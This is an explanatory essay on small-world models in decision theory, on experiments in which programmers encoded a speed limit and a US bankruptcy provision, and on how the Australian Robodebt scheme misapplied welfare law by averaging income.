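Here P(sᵢ | s) is the probability of the finer state sᵢ given the coarse state s. Three quarters of the rain is drizzle, so the right value for "outdoors in the rain" is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 60 = 45. With 45 in place of 0, the two-state model also gives 78. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which extends decision theory to people who refine their values as well as their beliefs, uses a condition of this kind.

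People may well break it even when they are being careful. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (2024) studies people who judge a vague description by its worst possible instance, as the host did. The paper works out how consistent such a person's choices must be for an observer to recover their true preferences.

The host could not have found the mistake by asking which act is better in each new state. Indoors is better in both a downpour and drizzle, just as it was in rain, and only the margin changed. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* suggests refining a model further when two acts score nearly the same, but whether a gap is narrow depends on the size of the error in the values. The host's gap of 4 points was narrow compared with the 18-point error from ignoring drizzle.

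### What Savage admitted

Savage's definition of a small world rules out the host's mistake. He treats "outdoors in the rain" as an uncertain prospect whose expected utility in the grand world is 45. Under his definition, a person prefers one small-world act to another exactly when they prefer the corresponding act in the grand world, so adding detail cannot change the preference.

*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) objects that this retreats to an ideal in which people have already taken everything into account, even things they have not thought of. Real deliberation can change a decision by bringing in something new, so the paper proposes enlarging the model as time allows. The standard complaint is that someone who decides this way might accept one bet now and a conflicting one after more thought, which leaves them open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The paper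 replies that nobody who had committed to the first bet would then accept the second. That seems right when people remember their commitments. In any case, the host needs some account of how to decide before having thought of everything, and Savage's definition does not provide one.

Savage did admit that a small world can produce the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks there is a 50% chance that he will get his holiday. A convertible is worth 90 to him if he does and 30 if he doesn't, so it is worth 60 on average. A bet that pays a convertible if he gets the holiday is worth 0.5 × 90 = 45 to him, the same as a lottery ticket with a 75% chance of a convertible (0.75 × 60 = 45). An observer who knew only Jones's choices would conclude that he thinks the holiday is 75% likely.

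In Savage's general formula, P(B) is the person's real probability for an event B, Q(B) is the probability that the small world yields, and g and h are two prizes, with h the better:

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

E stands for the average value, and E(h − g | B) for the average value if B happens. The two probabilities agree when learning about B does not change how much better h is than g. Savage called a small world that satisfies all his postulates a pseudo-microcosm, and reserved "microcosm" for one that also has the right probabilities. (Jones's case is a cut-down version. The postulates require infinitely many states, and Savage's own example uses the points of a square.)

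Jones can safely use the 75% to choose between bets on convertibles. But if he applies it to a bet that pays 100 on the holiday, he will value that bet at 75 when it is worth 50. He can also go wrong by using his real probability. If he multiplies 50% by the convertible's average value of 60, he will value the original bet at 30 and take cash worth 35 instead. Both numbers are correct, but multiplying them assumes that the car's value doesn't depend on the holiday.

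### When to trust a small world

Savage thought there was little danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm. He gave the example of a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The numbers normally have no bearing on the rest of the person's life, so the value of a prize does not depend on them. A prize with the same value in every circumstance would also reveal the true probabilities, but Savage conceded that identifying one requires taking the grand world rather seriously. He found no test that people could apply in practice, and called this a reason for caution.

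In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce holds that someone who acts on a small-world decision needs reason to think the same act would still be best in the grand world. He also favours a formula for expected utility that gives the same answer however finely one divides the states, as the averaging rule did for the party. These requirements clarify what a trustworthy small world has to achieve, but the host already had to think about drizzle to know that 45 was the right value for "outdoors in the rain".

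Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, doubts that a grand world exists for the small one to match. He argues that people cannot have a coherent standard of evaluation that covers everything they might care about. Instead, they construct beliefs, desires and preferences for each decision, in light of the goal they have adopted for it. An apparent drawback is that the same person may rationally prefer different acts under different framings. Kim can still criticise the party host for leaving out something that obviously bears on the host's goal, which was presumably a good party. It is harder to say what he should tell someone who prefers different acts under two reasonable framings.

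In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) also holds that people construct their small worlds. He describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, comparing the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and sometimes a different argument is better. This fits Savage's difficulty well, because the lottery drum, the case in which he felt safe, is a game of chance.

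### Why data cannot refute a norm

Savage saw two uses for the postulates. They can predict how people will choose, though he thought them crude and often wrong for this purpose. They can also serve as a standard of consistency, like the rules of logic, which was the use he cared about. Evidence that people break the postulates counts against them as predictions but not obviously as a standard, since people also make mistakes in arithmetic and nobody revises arithmetic as a result.

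*Normative Models and Their Success* (Beck and Jahn, 2021) describes a medical example in which researchers asked people to rank treatments. Some treatments gave a certain number of extra years of life, while others carried a risk of immediate death. The researchers fitted the answers to cumulative prospect theory, a model designed to describe how people really choose. From that they derived an expected-utility model of how each person should have ranked the treatments. Where a person's answers disagreed with this second model, the researchers corrected the answers, so no answer could have counted against expected utility.

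Results are also a poor test of a decision. If the host holds the party outdoors and it pours, the decision may still have been right, since the model gave a downpour a 10% chance.

Savage proposed a different test, asking how you would react if you noticed that you were violating a postulate. If he found that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he would feel uncomfortable, much as he would on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and would have no trouble reversing one of the preferences. He admitted that he could not refute someone who felt no such discomfort. Shafer argues that Savage's case for the postulates relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so Savage cannot dismiss the evidence as a record of people's mistakes.

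### How a false model can guide

Models used to advise real people usually rest on false assumptions about them. Beck and Jahn use Mark Colyvan's distinction between two kinds of idealisation. A normative idealisation is a standard that people don't meet but should. The usual example is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A descriptive idealisation is a false assumption that modellers make only to simplify the mathematics.

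Continuity is a descriptive assumption. It says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, there is some exact probability at which you are indifferent between B and a gamble on A or C. For instance, if you prefer two pounds to one pound, and one pound to death, continuity implies that you are indifferent between one pound for certain and two pounds with some tiny risk of death. This is more plausible than it sounds, because, as Savage points out, people do cross the road to greet a friend, which carries a small risk of death. But nobody's preferences are precise enough to determine the exact probability, and people have no duty to make them that precise.

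Continuity is false, so advice that depends on it needs a justification. One proposal is that a normative model works like an ordinary argument: you ought to live healthily; you can't do so without regular exercise; so you ought to exercise regularly. But that argument gives you no reason to exercise if its factual premise is false, and the same applies to a model that assumes continuity. A defender can say that continuity is close enough to the truth. Beck and Jahn reply that how close is enough depends on what the model is for. If its purpose is to give correct advice, we have to know which advice is correct before we can judge whether the assumptions are close enough, and then we no longer need the model.

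They raise a similar objection to varying the idealisations to see whether the advice changes. Some of the advice will always change, and we can't tell whether that matters unless we know which advice should have stayed the same. This objection seems too strong for a single decision. The party host can try different values for "outdoors in the rain" and find that anything above 10 favours holding the party outdoors. The host then only has to judge whether the true value is likely to be above 10, which doesn't require knowing the right answer first.

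Beck and Jahn prefer what they call the extending account. Suppose a student of decision theory has firm and justified views about many choices, and an expected-utility model reproduces most of them from a few assumptions. The model has then captured a pattern in the student's judgements, which gives the student some reason to follow the model in a case where they have no firm view. Continuity can be false without undermining this reason, because it is assumed in order to help reproduce the pattern. Beck and Jahn accept that the reason is fairly weak, and that the model gives no guidance to someone with no justified judgements. They leave open what to do when two models fit the same judgements but give different answers in the new case.

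That last problem looks serious. *Mathematical models* (2024) illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $2 each and oranges at $1 each. The total does not determine how many of each they bought. Judgements about lotteries may likewise fit several rules that give different answers about careers or marriages. If the student's firm judgements all come from small worlds, the extending account gives no assurance that the pattern holds in large ones.

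Other philosophers of normative modelling are less worried by false assumptions. Colyvan argues that modellers can justify idealisations in much the same way in descriptive and normative models. Beck and Jahn think this ignores where a model's authority comes from. Successful predictions can justify a false assumption in a predictive model, but a normative model has no equally clear record of success. Michael Titelbaum compares normative models with other ways of finding out what people ought to do, and assumes that philosophers can use them side by side. Beck and Jahn object that the other methods have to come first, since they supply the judgements that the model extends.

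Joe Roussos makes a related case about formal epistemology, which uses mathematics to study rational belief. He argues that many of its formulas are false if treated as theories, and that the field fares better if treated as modelling, because modellers have experience in handling useful falsehoods. He accepts that this makes the step from a model to a claim about what people ought to believe less direct, and that each model serves only limited purposes. His view explains why false assumptions need not discredit the whole field, but someone with a particular decision to make still has to work out which of the model's results depend on those assumptions.

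### Truth, purpose and model-land

Descriptive models are harder to test than this contrast suggests. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant establish that the model is true, not just check that a program meets its specification. Natural systems are open, so they depend on conditions that the modeller never fully knows. Different models can also produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out. A match with observations therefore only partly supports a model.

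*Mathematical models* reports a later argument by Oreskes that a failed prediction does not show whether the fault lies in the model's theory, the data used to calibrate it, the choice of boundaries or the algorithm. The same is true of bad advice. If the host regrets following the two-state model, he or she cannot tell from the regret alone whether the fault was in the forecast, the value given to rain, or the rule of maximising expected utility.

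Wendy Parker argues that people should evaluate a model by its adequacy for a purpose, not by how truly it represents the world as a whole. Adequacy depends on who is using the model, how and in what circumstances, as well as on how well it fits its subject. The host's two-state model is adequate for deciding whether to hang paper lanterns in the garden, if drizzle ruins them as surely as a downpour does, but not for deciding where to hold the party. Asking whether the model is adequate for a particular decision is more useful than asking whether "Rain" is the true description of the weather. But when the purpose is advice, Beck and Jahn's problem returns, because judging adequacy requires an independent idea of what good advice is.

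People can also keep using a model that is inadequate for its stated purpose. *Mathematical models* retells a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a weather officer in the US Army Air Corps during the Second World War. Statisticians there found that the month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. The reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

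Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith's *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) describes a subtler version of this mistake. Model-land is their name for the imaginary place where all of a model's assumptions hold. An act can be the best possible one there and a poor one in the world, and calculating more precisely inside the model doesn't reduce the difference. The paper describes two ways out of model-land. When people make the same kind of forecast repeatedly, as with tomorrow's weather, they can keep comparing the model with new data. Otherwise, they have to rely on experts to judge how the model differs from the world. The host can check the rain forecast against new data, but not the value of 0 for a party in the rain. Somebody has to question that value by asking what kind of rain it is based on.

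## Statutes written as computer programs

Legislatures write statutes for officials and judges to apply one case at a time, but a programmer who turns a statute into software has to settle every case in advance, including the ones nobody has thought of. Supporters hope such software will make the law more consistent, cheaper to apply and easier to use for people who can't afford a lawyer. In two experiments, researchers gave the same short piece of law to many programmers working separately, so we can compare the assumptions each of them added.

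### A speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti reported the first experiment in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They chose a speed limit because few laws look easier to automate. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* explains that speeding is a strict liability offence, so it doesn't matter what the driver knew or intended. A program seems to need only to compare the car's speed with the limit.

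The researchers took the speeds for a real commute from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and compiled the matching speed limits by hand. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Each of the 52 students worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that would count the violations and issue mock tickets. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. A third group worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked and which the researchers also explained aloud.

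Beyer (2023) reports in *Can We Harness AI?* that the "letter" group issued 498 tickets and the "intent" group issued one. The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the driver rarely exceeded the limit of 55 miles per hour, never by more than 10. Beyer does not say whether the ticket counts are averages over each group's programs. Individual programs ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

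Part of this spread comes from tolerance. Police officers usually overlook an excess of 5 to 10 miles per hour, and some students in the "letter" group noticed that their programs were far stricter than any officer would be. Most of the rest comes from the speed limit not specifying what counts as one offence. Suppose the limit is 55 and a sensor takes a reading every second. Twelve readings in a row (invented for this example) are 54, 56, 57, 56, 55, 56, 58, 61, 58, 54, 56 and 54.

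| What counts as one offence | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| Each reading above 55 | 8 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 3 |
| Each run above 55, ignoring gaps of one reading | 1 |
| Each run above 60, to allow a tolerance of 5 | 1 |
| Each run above 65, to allow a tolerance of 10 | 0 |

All five rules are reasonable readings of "issue a ticket for speeding", but they can produce odd results. Under the first, a sensor that took two readings a second would roughly double the tickets for the same drive. Under the second, a driver who hovers around the limit gets more tickets than one who does a steady 60. The car in the recorded drive did hover around the limit, because hills pushed it over even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

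Legislators had little reason to define what counts as one speeding offence, because an officer who caught a speeding driver would normally stop the car, and that counted as one. In the terms of the Warsaw example, the law relied on a domain assumption that speed checks are occasional and end with a stop. Continuous recording makes the assumption false, although neither the law nor anyone's driving has changed.

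In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote many laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion", and that an algorithm forces somebody to make all the decisions about context beforehand. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that an agency that automates one stage should deliberately keep human judgement, or plain inefficiency, in another. They acknowledge a drawback, since automated enforcement is more consistent and can reduce bias from officers' discretion.

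Programmers can instead write the leniency into the program, and red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. But once drivers know about a fixed tolerance of 5 miles per hour, a speed limit of 55 is hard to distinguish from a limit of 60. An officer, by contrast, can let one driver off without promising the same to the next.

The legislature could fix the main problem with one sentence, for instance that a continuous period above the limit is a single offence. The third group's specification was an attempt at this kind of precision. But someone has to notice that the sentence is missing, then choose between versions of it that punish different drivers. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Hartzog and Conti warned against leaving such details to outside contractors, because settling them requires the authority to make rules. They also wanted a body to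 set standards for these systems, and code that anyone can inspect. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree only if she could add a backdoor for herself.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this sort of difficulty in 1958, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, and that whoever applies the rule in a doubtful case has to make a choice that the rule does not determine.

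In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this the open texture of law, and gave two reasons why careful drafting cannot remove it. Legislators do not know every combination of circumstances the future will bring, so their aims are also partly undecided. When they banned vehicles, they had decided that a quiet park was worth excluding cars, but not whether it was worth excluding a child's electric toy car, because the question had never come up.

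Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because a word can be clear in every case so far and become doubtful when something new appears. For example, deciding what counts as one speeding offence gave little trouble until machines could record a car's speed every second.

The program needs a test for what counts as a vehicle, and that test must return true or false for every input. If the test is a list of cars, lorries and motorcycles, electric scooters may enter because nobody listed them. If the test is "has wheels and a motor", electric wheelchairs may not enter. In both cases the program returns an answer immediately, with no sign that the legislators never considered the question, whereas a judge who meets the first electric scooter at least knows that it is new.

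The programmer can add a third answer, "refer this case to a person". It is hard to specify when the program should give that answer, because nobody can list the unforeseen cases. Listing the clear cases and referring everything else is safer, but then the program is useful only if most cases are clear.

Lon Fuller, who debated the example with Hart, doubted that the rule was clear even in core cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet it is not obvious that the rule should keep it out. If Fuller is right, a list of clear cases depends on the hidden assumption that the things on it will be in the park for the usual reasons.

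### How much law is determinate

Harry Surden, another legal scholar, holds that some areas of law cause more of this trouble than others. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) summarises his "variable determinacy thesis". Law is determinate to the extent that the officials who apply it have little room to reach different conclusions, so that outcomes are predictable. A fixed set of rules can model highly determinate law, and a computer can apply those rules. Personal income tax is the usual example. Much of criminal law is far less determinate because it depends on judgements about blame.

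Governments have mostly followed this advice, automating rule-like provisions and leaving vaguer standards to people. Others disagree with it. Some enthusiasts think that all law can become code, and that removing its ambiguity would improve it. Some critics think that computers can apply only rules that people have already made unambiguous, which excludes most law.

Surden acknowledges that tax software involves judgement. When he moderated the session on the speeding experiment, he pointed out that TurboTax, a popular American tax program, contains many interpretations and design decisions that the tax authority accepts more or less without question. This is consistent with determinacy being a matter of degree. But even if a provision's meaning is determinate for lawyers, the person who encodes it may not find that meaning.

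### Debts that survive bankruptcy

Escher and colleagues tested this with part of 11 USC 523(a), a provision of the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy cancels many debts to give people a fresh start, and the provision lists debts that it does not cancel. The excerpt contained three kinds:

- debts for fraud or similar wrongdoing in a position of trust, embezzlement or larceny;
- domestic support obligations, such as child support and alimony;
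- student debts, unless keeping them alive would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

The relationship between these items is unambiguous. Courts all treat the list as separate kinds of debt and judge each debt on its own. In the notation used for duties, a debt on this list survives when F ∨ S ∨ (E ∧ ¬H), where F, S and E mean that the debt arose from fraud, support or education, and H means that repaying it would cause undue hardship. If a person owes both child support and student loans, courts therefore decide separately whether each debt survives.

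"Undue hardship" is the open-ended part of the rule, and courts use two standards to interpret it. Most federal appeals courts follow the *Brunner* standard, which requires debtors to prove that they cannot keep up a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The First and Eighth Circuits instead consider the totality of the circumstances, including the debtor's past, present and likely future resources, reasonable living expenses, and any other relevant facts. This standard is more lenient because more kinds of evidence can support the debtor. Both standards leave the judge some discretion.

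Of the fifteen teams, nine had only computer scientists (five working alone and four in pairs), and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates with industry experience, and the legal experts were second- or third-year law students who had done professional legal work. Each team built a web tool that asks people about their situation and predicts whether the provision applies to them. The teams could use the internet and had up to five hours, and every team finished with at least half an hour to spare.

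| | Computer science teams (9) | Mixed teams (6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The clear part** | | |
| Correct advice on all three kinds of debt | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or incomplete advice | 8 | 5 |
| **The open-ended part** | | |
| Left hardship out | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated "undue hardship" for the user to interpret | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Made a court standard stricter | 0 | 5 |
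| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Thirteen of the fifteen tools got the clear part wrong. A common error was to stop too early. For example, some tools gave their answer as soon as a user reported owing child support, without asking about other debts. A debtor may have any of eight combinations of the three kinds of debt, including none, and a tool that stops at the first "yes" gives complete advice for only four of them. Somebody with child support and student loans would not be told that the loans might be cancelled for hardship. These programmers had in effect turned a rule about debts into a rule about debtors, which is harmless only if nobody has more than one kind of debt.

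Other teams made the items depend on each other and concluded that a person could escape a debt for fraud by enrolling as a student. In one pair, a programmer objected that this "doesn't seem right", but the two decided that was what the text meant.

Computer scientists mostly thought the task was easy and that they could find the meaning in the words alone. They spent a median of about 7 minutes on legal research, compared with 31 minutes for the legal experts. They searched for terms such as "dependents" without adding "bankruptcy", and so found definitions from tax law. One said they did not need to understand the reasoning behind the statute because they were only asking questions. The only pair that produced a correct tool first disagreed about whether the items depended on each other, then looked it up.

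The mixed teams failed for a different reason. The legal experts made no mistakes when they discussed the law directly, but five of the six teams relied on a written outline or flowchart to pass the design to the programmer. These outlines were often incomplete. Some did not show whether a "yes" should lead to the next question or end the session, and others did not cover people with several kinds of debt. The programmers then treated the outline as the specification, so the software could match it and still misstate the law. In one team, the legal expert noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, but the programmer answered that any problem was "with the questions" in the outline, and they left the tool as it was.

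Testing did little to help, partly because the teams saw it as a technical job. In half of the mixed teams, the legal expert took no part in it. One programmer saw an error, ran the tool again with slightly different inputs, and said that it now worked. The researchers found the errors by inventing debtors with several kinds of debt and checking the advice each one received. Anyone who knew the right answers could use this fairly simple method on a finished tool, whether a person or a language model had written the code.

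In the mixed team that succeeded, the legal expert asked how the program's files were connected and eventually wrote the design as rough code with explicit conditions. The programmer asked about court decisions that the legal expert read aloud. Their tool built its final message by joining separate pieces of advice on each kind of debt.

### How undue hardship became harsher

None of the nine computer science teams recognised "undue hardship" as a term that needed legal interpretation. Three found the *Brunner* standard online but left it out to stick to the statute's wording. Asking users whether they suffer undue hardship is faithful to the text, but it leaves the hardest question to the people least able to answer it. The two teams that borrowed a definition from disability law overlooked that it concerned hardship to employers.

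All six legal experts saw the ambiguity. Five of the mixed teams made the standard stricter to fit it into code. Three used only *Brunner*, and two merged the two standards in a way that no court does. Many of the legal experts replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. One tool asked whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have allowed debtors more than that, including small recreations such as watching television or keeping a pet.

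These teams probably did not want to be hard on debtors. They wanted conditions that a program could test and a user could understand, and the precise conditions they found happened to be strict. A generous threshold, such as twice the poverty line, would have been just as easy to program, but it would have been more visibly a policy choice than the poverty line itself, which looks official and so seems like a neutral substitute.

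### Confidence and its limits

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they would put their tool on a website that gives legal advice to the public. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six legal experts said yes. The researchers then asked whether court clerks without legal training could use the tool to decide cases, with its output recorded as the official result. Fifteen computer scientists said yes, but no legal expert did. The computer scientists generally regarded any remaining faults as bugs that testing would remove. The legal experts thought that the tools left out too much of how courts work.

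Long conversations with legal experts may have made programmers more reluctant to let their tools decide cases. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their legal partners both refused to allow it. One of those partners had spent more than 20 minutes explaining the provision. In another team, the legal expert spent less than one minute explaining it, and the programmer was happy for the tool to replace the judge. Two people are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern makes sense because someone who has heard how judges reason has a better idea of what the program omits.

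Escher and colleagues concede that their setting resembles a hackathon or a small charity's project more than a company that has refined its tax software for decades. Their participants were new to legal software, and the study concerns American law, which relies heavily on earlier court decisions. The sample is also too small for the difference between one correct tool in six and one in nine to be meaningful. The experiment therefore shows that adding a lawyer does not guarantee a correct tool, but it does not establish that adding one is useless.

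The results do not refute Surden's thesis either. It concerns whether legal officials would agree on the outcome, and in the clear part of the provision they do. But they agree because they share background knowledge about how bankruptcy works, most of which is not in the excerpt. For them, judging each debt separately was an assumption too familiar to write down. A determinate law is therefore a good candidate for software, but it is not necessarily easy to translate.

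Similar errors have affected the public. Escher and colleagues cite a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term found in neither the law nor the official guidance. They also cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe. Government contractors sometimes leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids.

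### Programming languages for tax law

Better tools could at least make mistranslations easier to see. In most software, the code for one clause of a statute is scattered across many files, so a lawyer cannot compare the two. Researchers working on the French tax code have tried to keep each clause and its code together. The French tax administration computes income tax with programs in its own language, M, and researchers built a modern compiler for it called Mlang. M++ is a companion language from the same project. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes its aim as doing what the tax code does in the same way, "section by section, clause by clause". When parliament amends a clause, a programmer knows which piece of code to change.

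M++ is also clean enough for programmers to prove their code correct. Such a proof provides only verification, but the matching structure also helps with validation because a tax lawyer can check one clause at a time.

Catala, a related language for statutes more generally, places each piece of code next to the article it encodes, so that lawyers and programmers can read them together. It also lets programmers write a general rule first and add its exceptions later, as legislators usually do, without rewriting the rule. Its designers encoded the French rules on family benefits and found an error in the government's implementation.

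Writing a law as a program sometimes reveals a fault in the law itself. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a road transport regulation that machines are supposed to enforce using data from tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers drive and rest. The paper finds that such laws are sometimes ambiguous, though they should not be, and rewrites parts of the regulation in logic to show what a precise version would look like.

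A rule can be ambiguous even when none of its words are vague. Suppose a minute counts as driving if the driver drove during it, or if the minutes just before and after it both count as driving. The apparent purpose is to ignore very short pauses. Now suppose a driver drives for a minute, rests for two, and drives again. If both middle minutes count as rest, each is next to a minute that counts as rest, which is consistent with the rule. If both count as driving, each is between two minutes that count as driving, which is also consistent with the rule. Eight hours of sleep between two drives could likewise count entirely as rest or entirely as driving.

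No sensible official would count the night's sleep as driving, so people might use this rule for years without trouble. Anyone who writes it in logic has to add either that a minute counts as driving only if the rule requires it, or that "count" refers to the original recording. Both additions give the same result in this example, but whoever writes the logic still has to choose one explicitly.

### Law and code drafted together

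If encoding a law reveals its gaps, it would be useful to encode it before it is passed. This is part of the idea behind "rules as code", in which a government produces its rules in one version for people and another for machines. *Legislation as code*, a project page from a New Zealand government team called the Service Innovation Lab, quotes the OECD's description of the approach as "designing rules for human and machine consumption". The team experimented for three weeks with rewriting legislation as software. ACC, the country's public accident insurer, also tried the approach and found it valuable.

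If Congress had drafted 523(a) this way, a programmer would presumably have asked what to do about a person with two kinds of debt, and the drafters could have answered in the text. The programmer would also have asked what "undue hardship" means. Answering that question might do harm, because Congress may have preferred to let judges work out the meaning from real cases. Hart's argument implies that a legislature that defines everything in advance will sometimes bind itself to bad results in cases it could not foresee. Using a language model to draft the code would save labour but would not remove this choice, since the code would still have to apply *Brunner*, the other standard, or a new one.

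It also matters which version prevails when the text and the code disagree. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) presents a report by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, who warn that enacting legislation in code would put the country's constitutional arrangements at risk. They still favour drafting in code, and recommend it for two laws that were then under review, on resource management and internet filtering. As long as the text prevails, a debtor who gets wrong advice from a program can ask a court to correct it, but if the code were the enacted law, a tool that stopped at the first kind of debt would be correct by definition.

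## A welfare income test replaced by an average: Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they declared. The system misapplied the statute, and it took more than four years for the statute to prevail. The error can be explained with school arithmetic, and some officials knew about it before the scheme began.

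### The law and the scheme

In Australia, working-age benefits fall as the recipient's earnings rise. Recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, and the law based each fortnightly payment on what the person actually earned or received in that fortnight. Any money a person received without being entitled to it became a debt to the government.

The tax office had wage figures too, but for longer periods, typically a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used them:

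1. It took a person's wages for the tax year from the tax office.
2. It divided them evenly across the fortnights of that year.
3. It compared this average with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Where the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they did not show this, it demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have removed.

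### A simplified example

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, so it reaches zero when earnings reach $1,100. (The real rates were different and more complicated.) A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and claims the benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,600 a fortnight, stops claiming, and works for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year. She declares everything correctly.

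| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,600 |
| Earnings according to the average | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on the average | $0 | $0 |

She owes nothing, but the scheme would calculate a debt of $6,500. It would average her yearly wages of $33,800 to $1,300 a fortnight, which is too much to qualify for any benefit, and so claim back all 13 payments.

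Applying a rule to an average can give a different result from applying it to each period and then averaging. If b(x) is the benefit due on fortnightly earnings of x, then b(1,300) is zero, while the average of b over her 26 fortnights is $250. The two are sure to agree only if earnings are constant or b is a straight line over the whole range of earnings, but here b is flat, then slopes down, then is flat again.

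Averaging could still have produced false debts if the income test had been a straight line, because the scheme sought repayment only for the fortnights on benefit but included wages from the others in the average. Suppose a man earns $200 a fortnight for half the year and $1,000 for the other half, both on the sloping part of the test. He is on benefit only in the first half, when he receives the $450 a fortnight he is due. His average income is $600, on which he would be due $250, so the scheme would bill him for $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 over the 13 fortnights, although he owes nothing.

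Averaging can also understate a debt. If he had instead earned $600 a fortnight while on benefit, declared none of it, and earned nothing for the rest of the year, he would owe $3,250. Averaging his income to $300 a fortnight would produce a debt of only $1,300.

No better calculation could have fixed this, because the woman's yearly total of $33,800 is compatible with any debt from zero to $6,500, depending on when she earned it. Someone had to obtain the payslips and bank statements that contained this information.

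### Steady earnings, matching records and silence

In the terms used for the Warsaw landing, the requirement was to recover payments above people's entitlement. The specification was to bill anyone whose average income exceeded the income they had declared and who did not disprove the debt. Going from the requirement to the specification relied on at least three domain assumptions.

One assumption was that people on benefits earn a steady wage. The people the scheme dealt with are the least likely to do so, since many claim a benefit because their work is casual, seasonal or has just ended. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, adds in The Conversation that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who finishes a course and starts a full-time job in the middle of the tax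 year is in the same position as the woman in the example.

The scheme also assumed that tax office and Centrelink records described the same employment, which might not be true even for somebody on a steady wage. If an employer reported a three-month job as lasting all year, the program would spread the wages over the wrong fortnights. If the two agencies recorded the same employer under different names, one job could look like two.

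The last assumption was that people who did not disprove a debt owed it. Silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe nothing are more likely to reply than people who owe something. Suppose 100 people receive a letter, 80 of them owe nothing, and half of each group fails to reply. Of the 50 who are silent, 40 owe nothing, the same 80% as among all the recipients.

People had many innocent reasons for not replying. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from a job they had left five years earlier. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on the first class action settlement, notes that many recipients were vulnerable and "ill-equipped" to challenge a debt. If they did not challenge it, the government could deduct the money from future benefits, take it from a tax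 refund or bank account, or send private debt collectors.

This assumption mattered most because it decided what happened when the others failed. The scheme in effect left each recipient to check the calculation, and treated a missing answer as confirmation that it was correct. Many did answer. Of roughly 648,000 people in the class action, about 202,000 had debts that the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, so some of the overpayments were real.

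### What officials knew before the scheme began

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) traces the idea to a Human Services minute of June 2014. Its writers said that the law was no obstacle because section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act allowed income to be averaged. That section allows a form of averaging, but only in the circumstances it lists. Two officials involved later explained that they had seen no conflict with the fortnightly rule because averaging produced a notional fortnightly amount. An average has the right units, dollars per fortnight, but it isn't what the person earned in that fortnight. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found nothing to show that either official knew then that the method was unlawful.

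In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. That same year, Human Services compared averaged debts with ones that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of the averaged debts differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but the comparison was a direct test of the steady-earnings assumption, which failed before the scheme had billed anyone.

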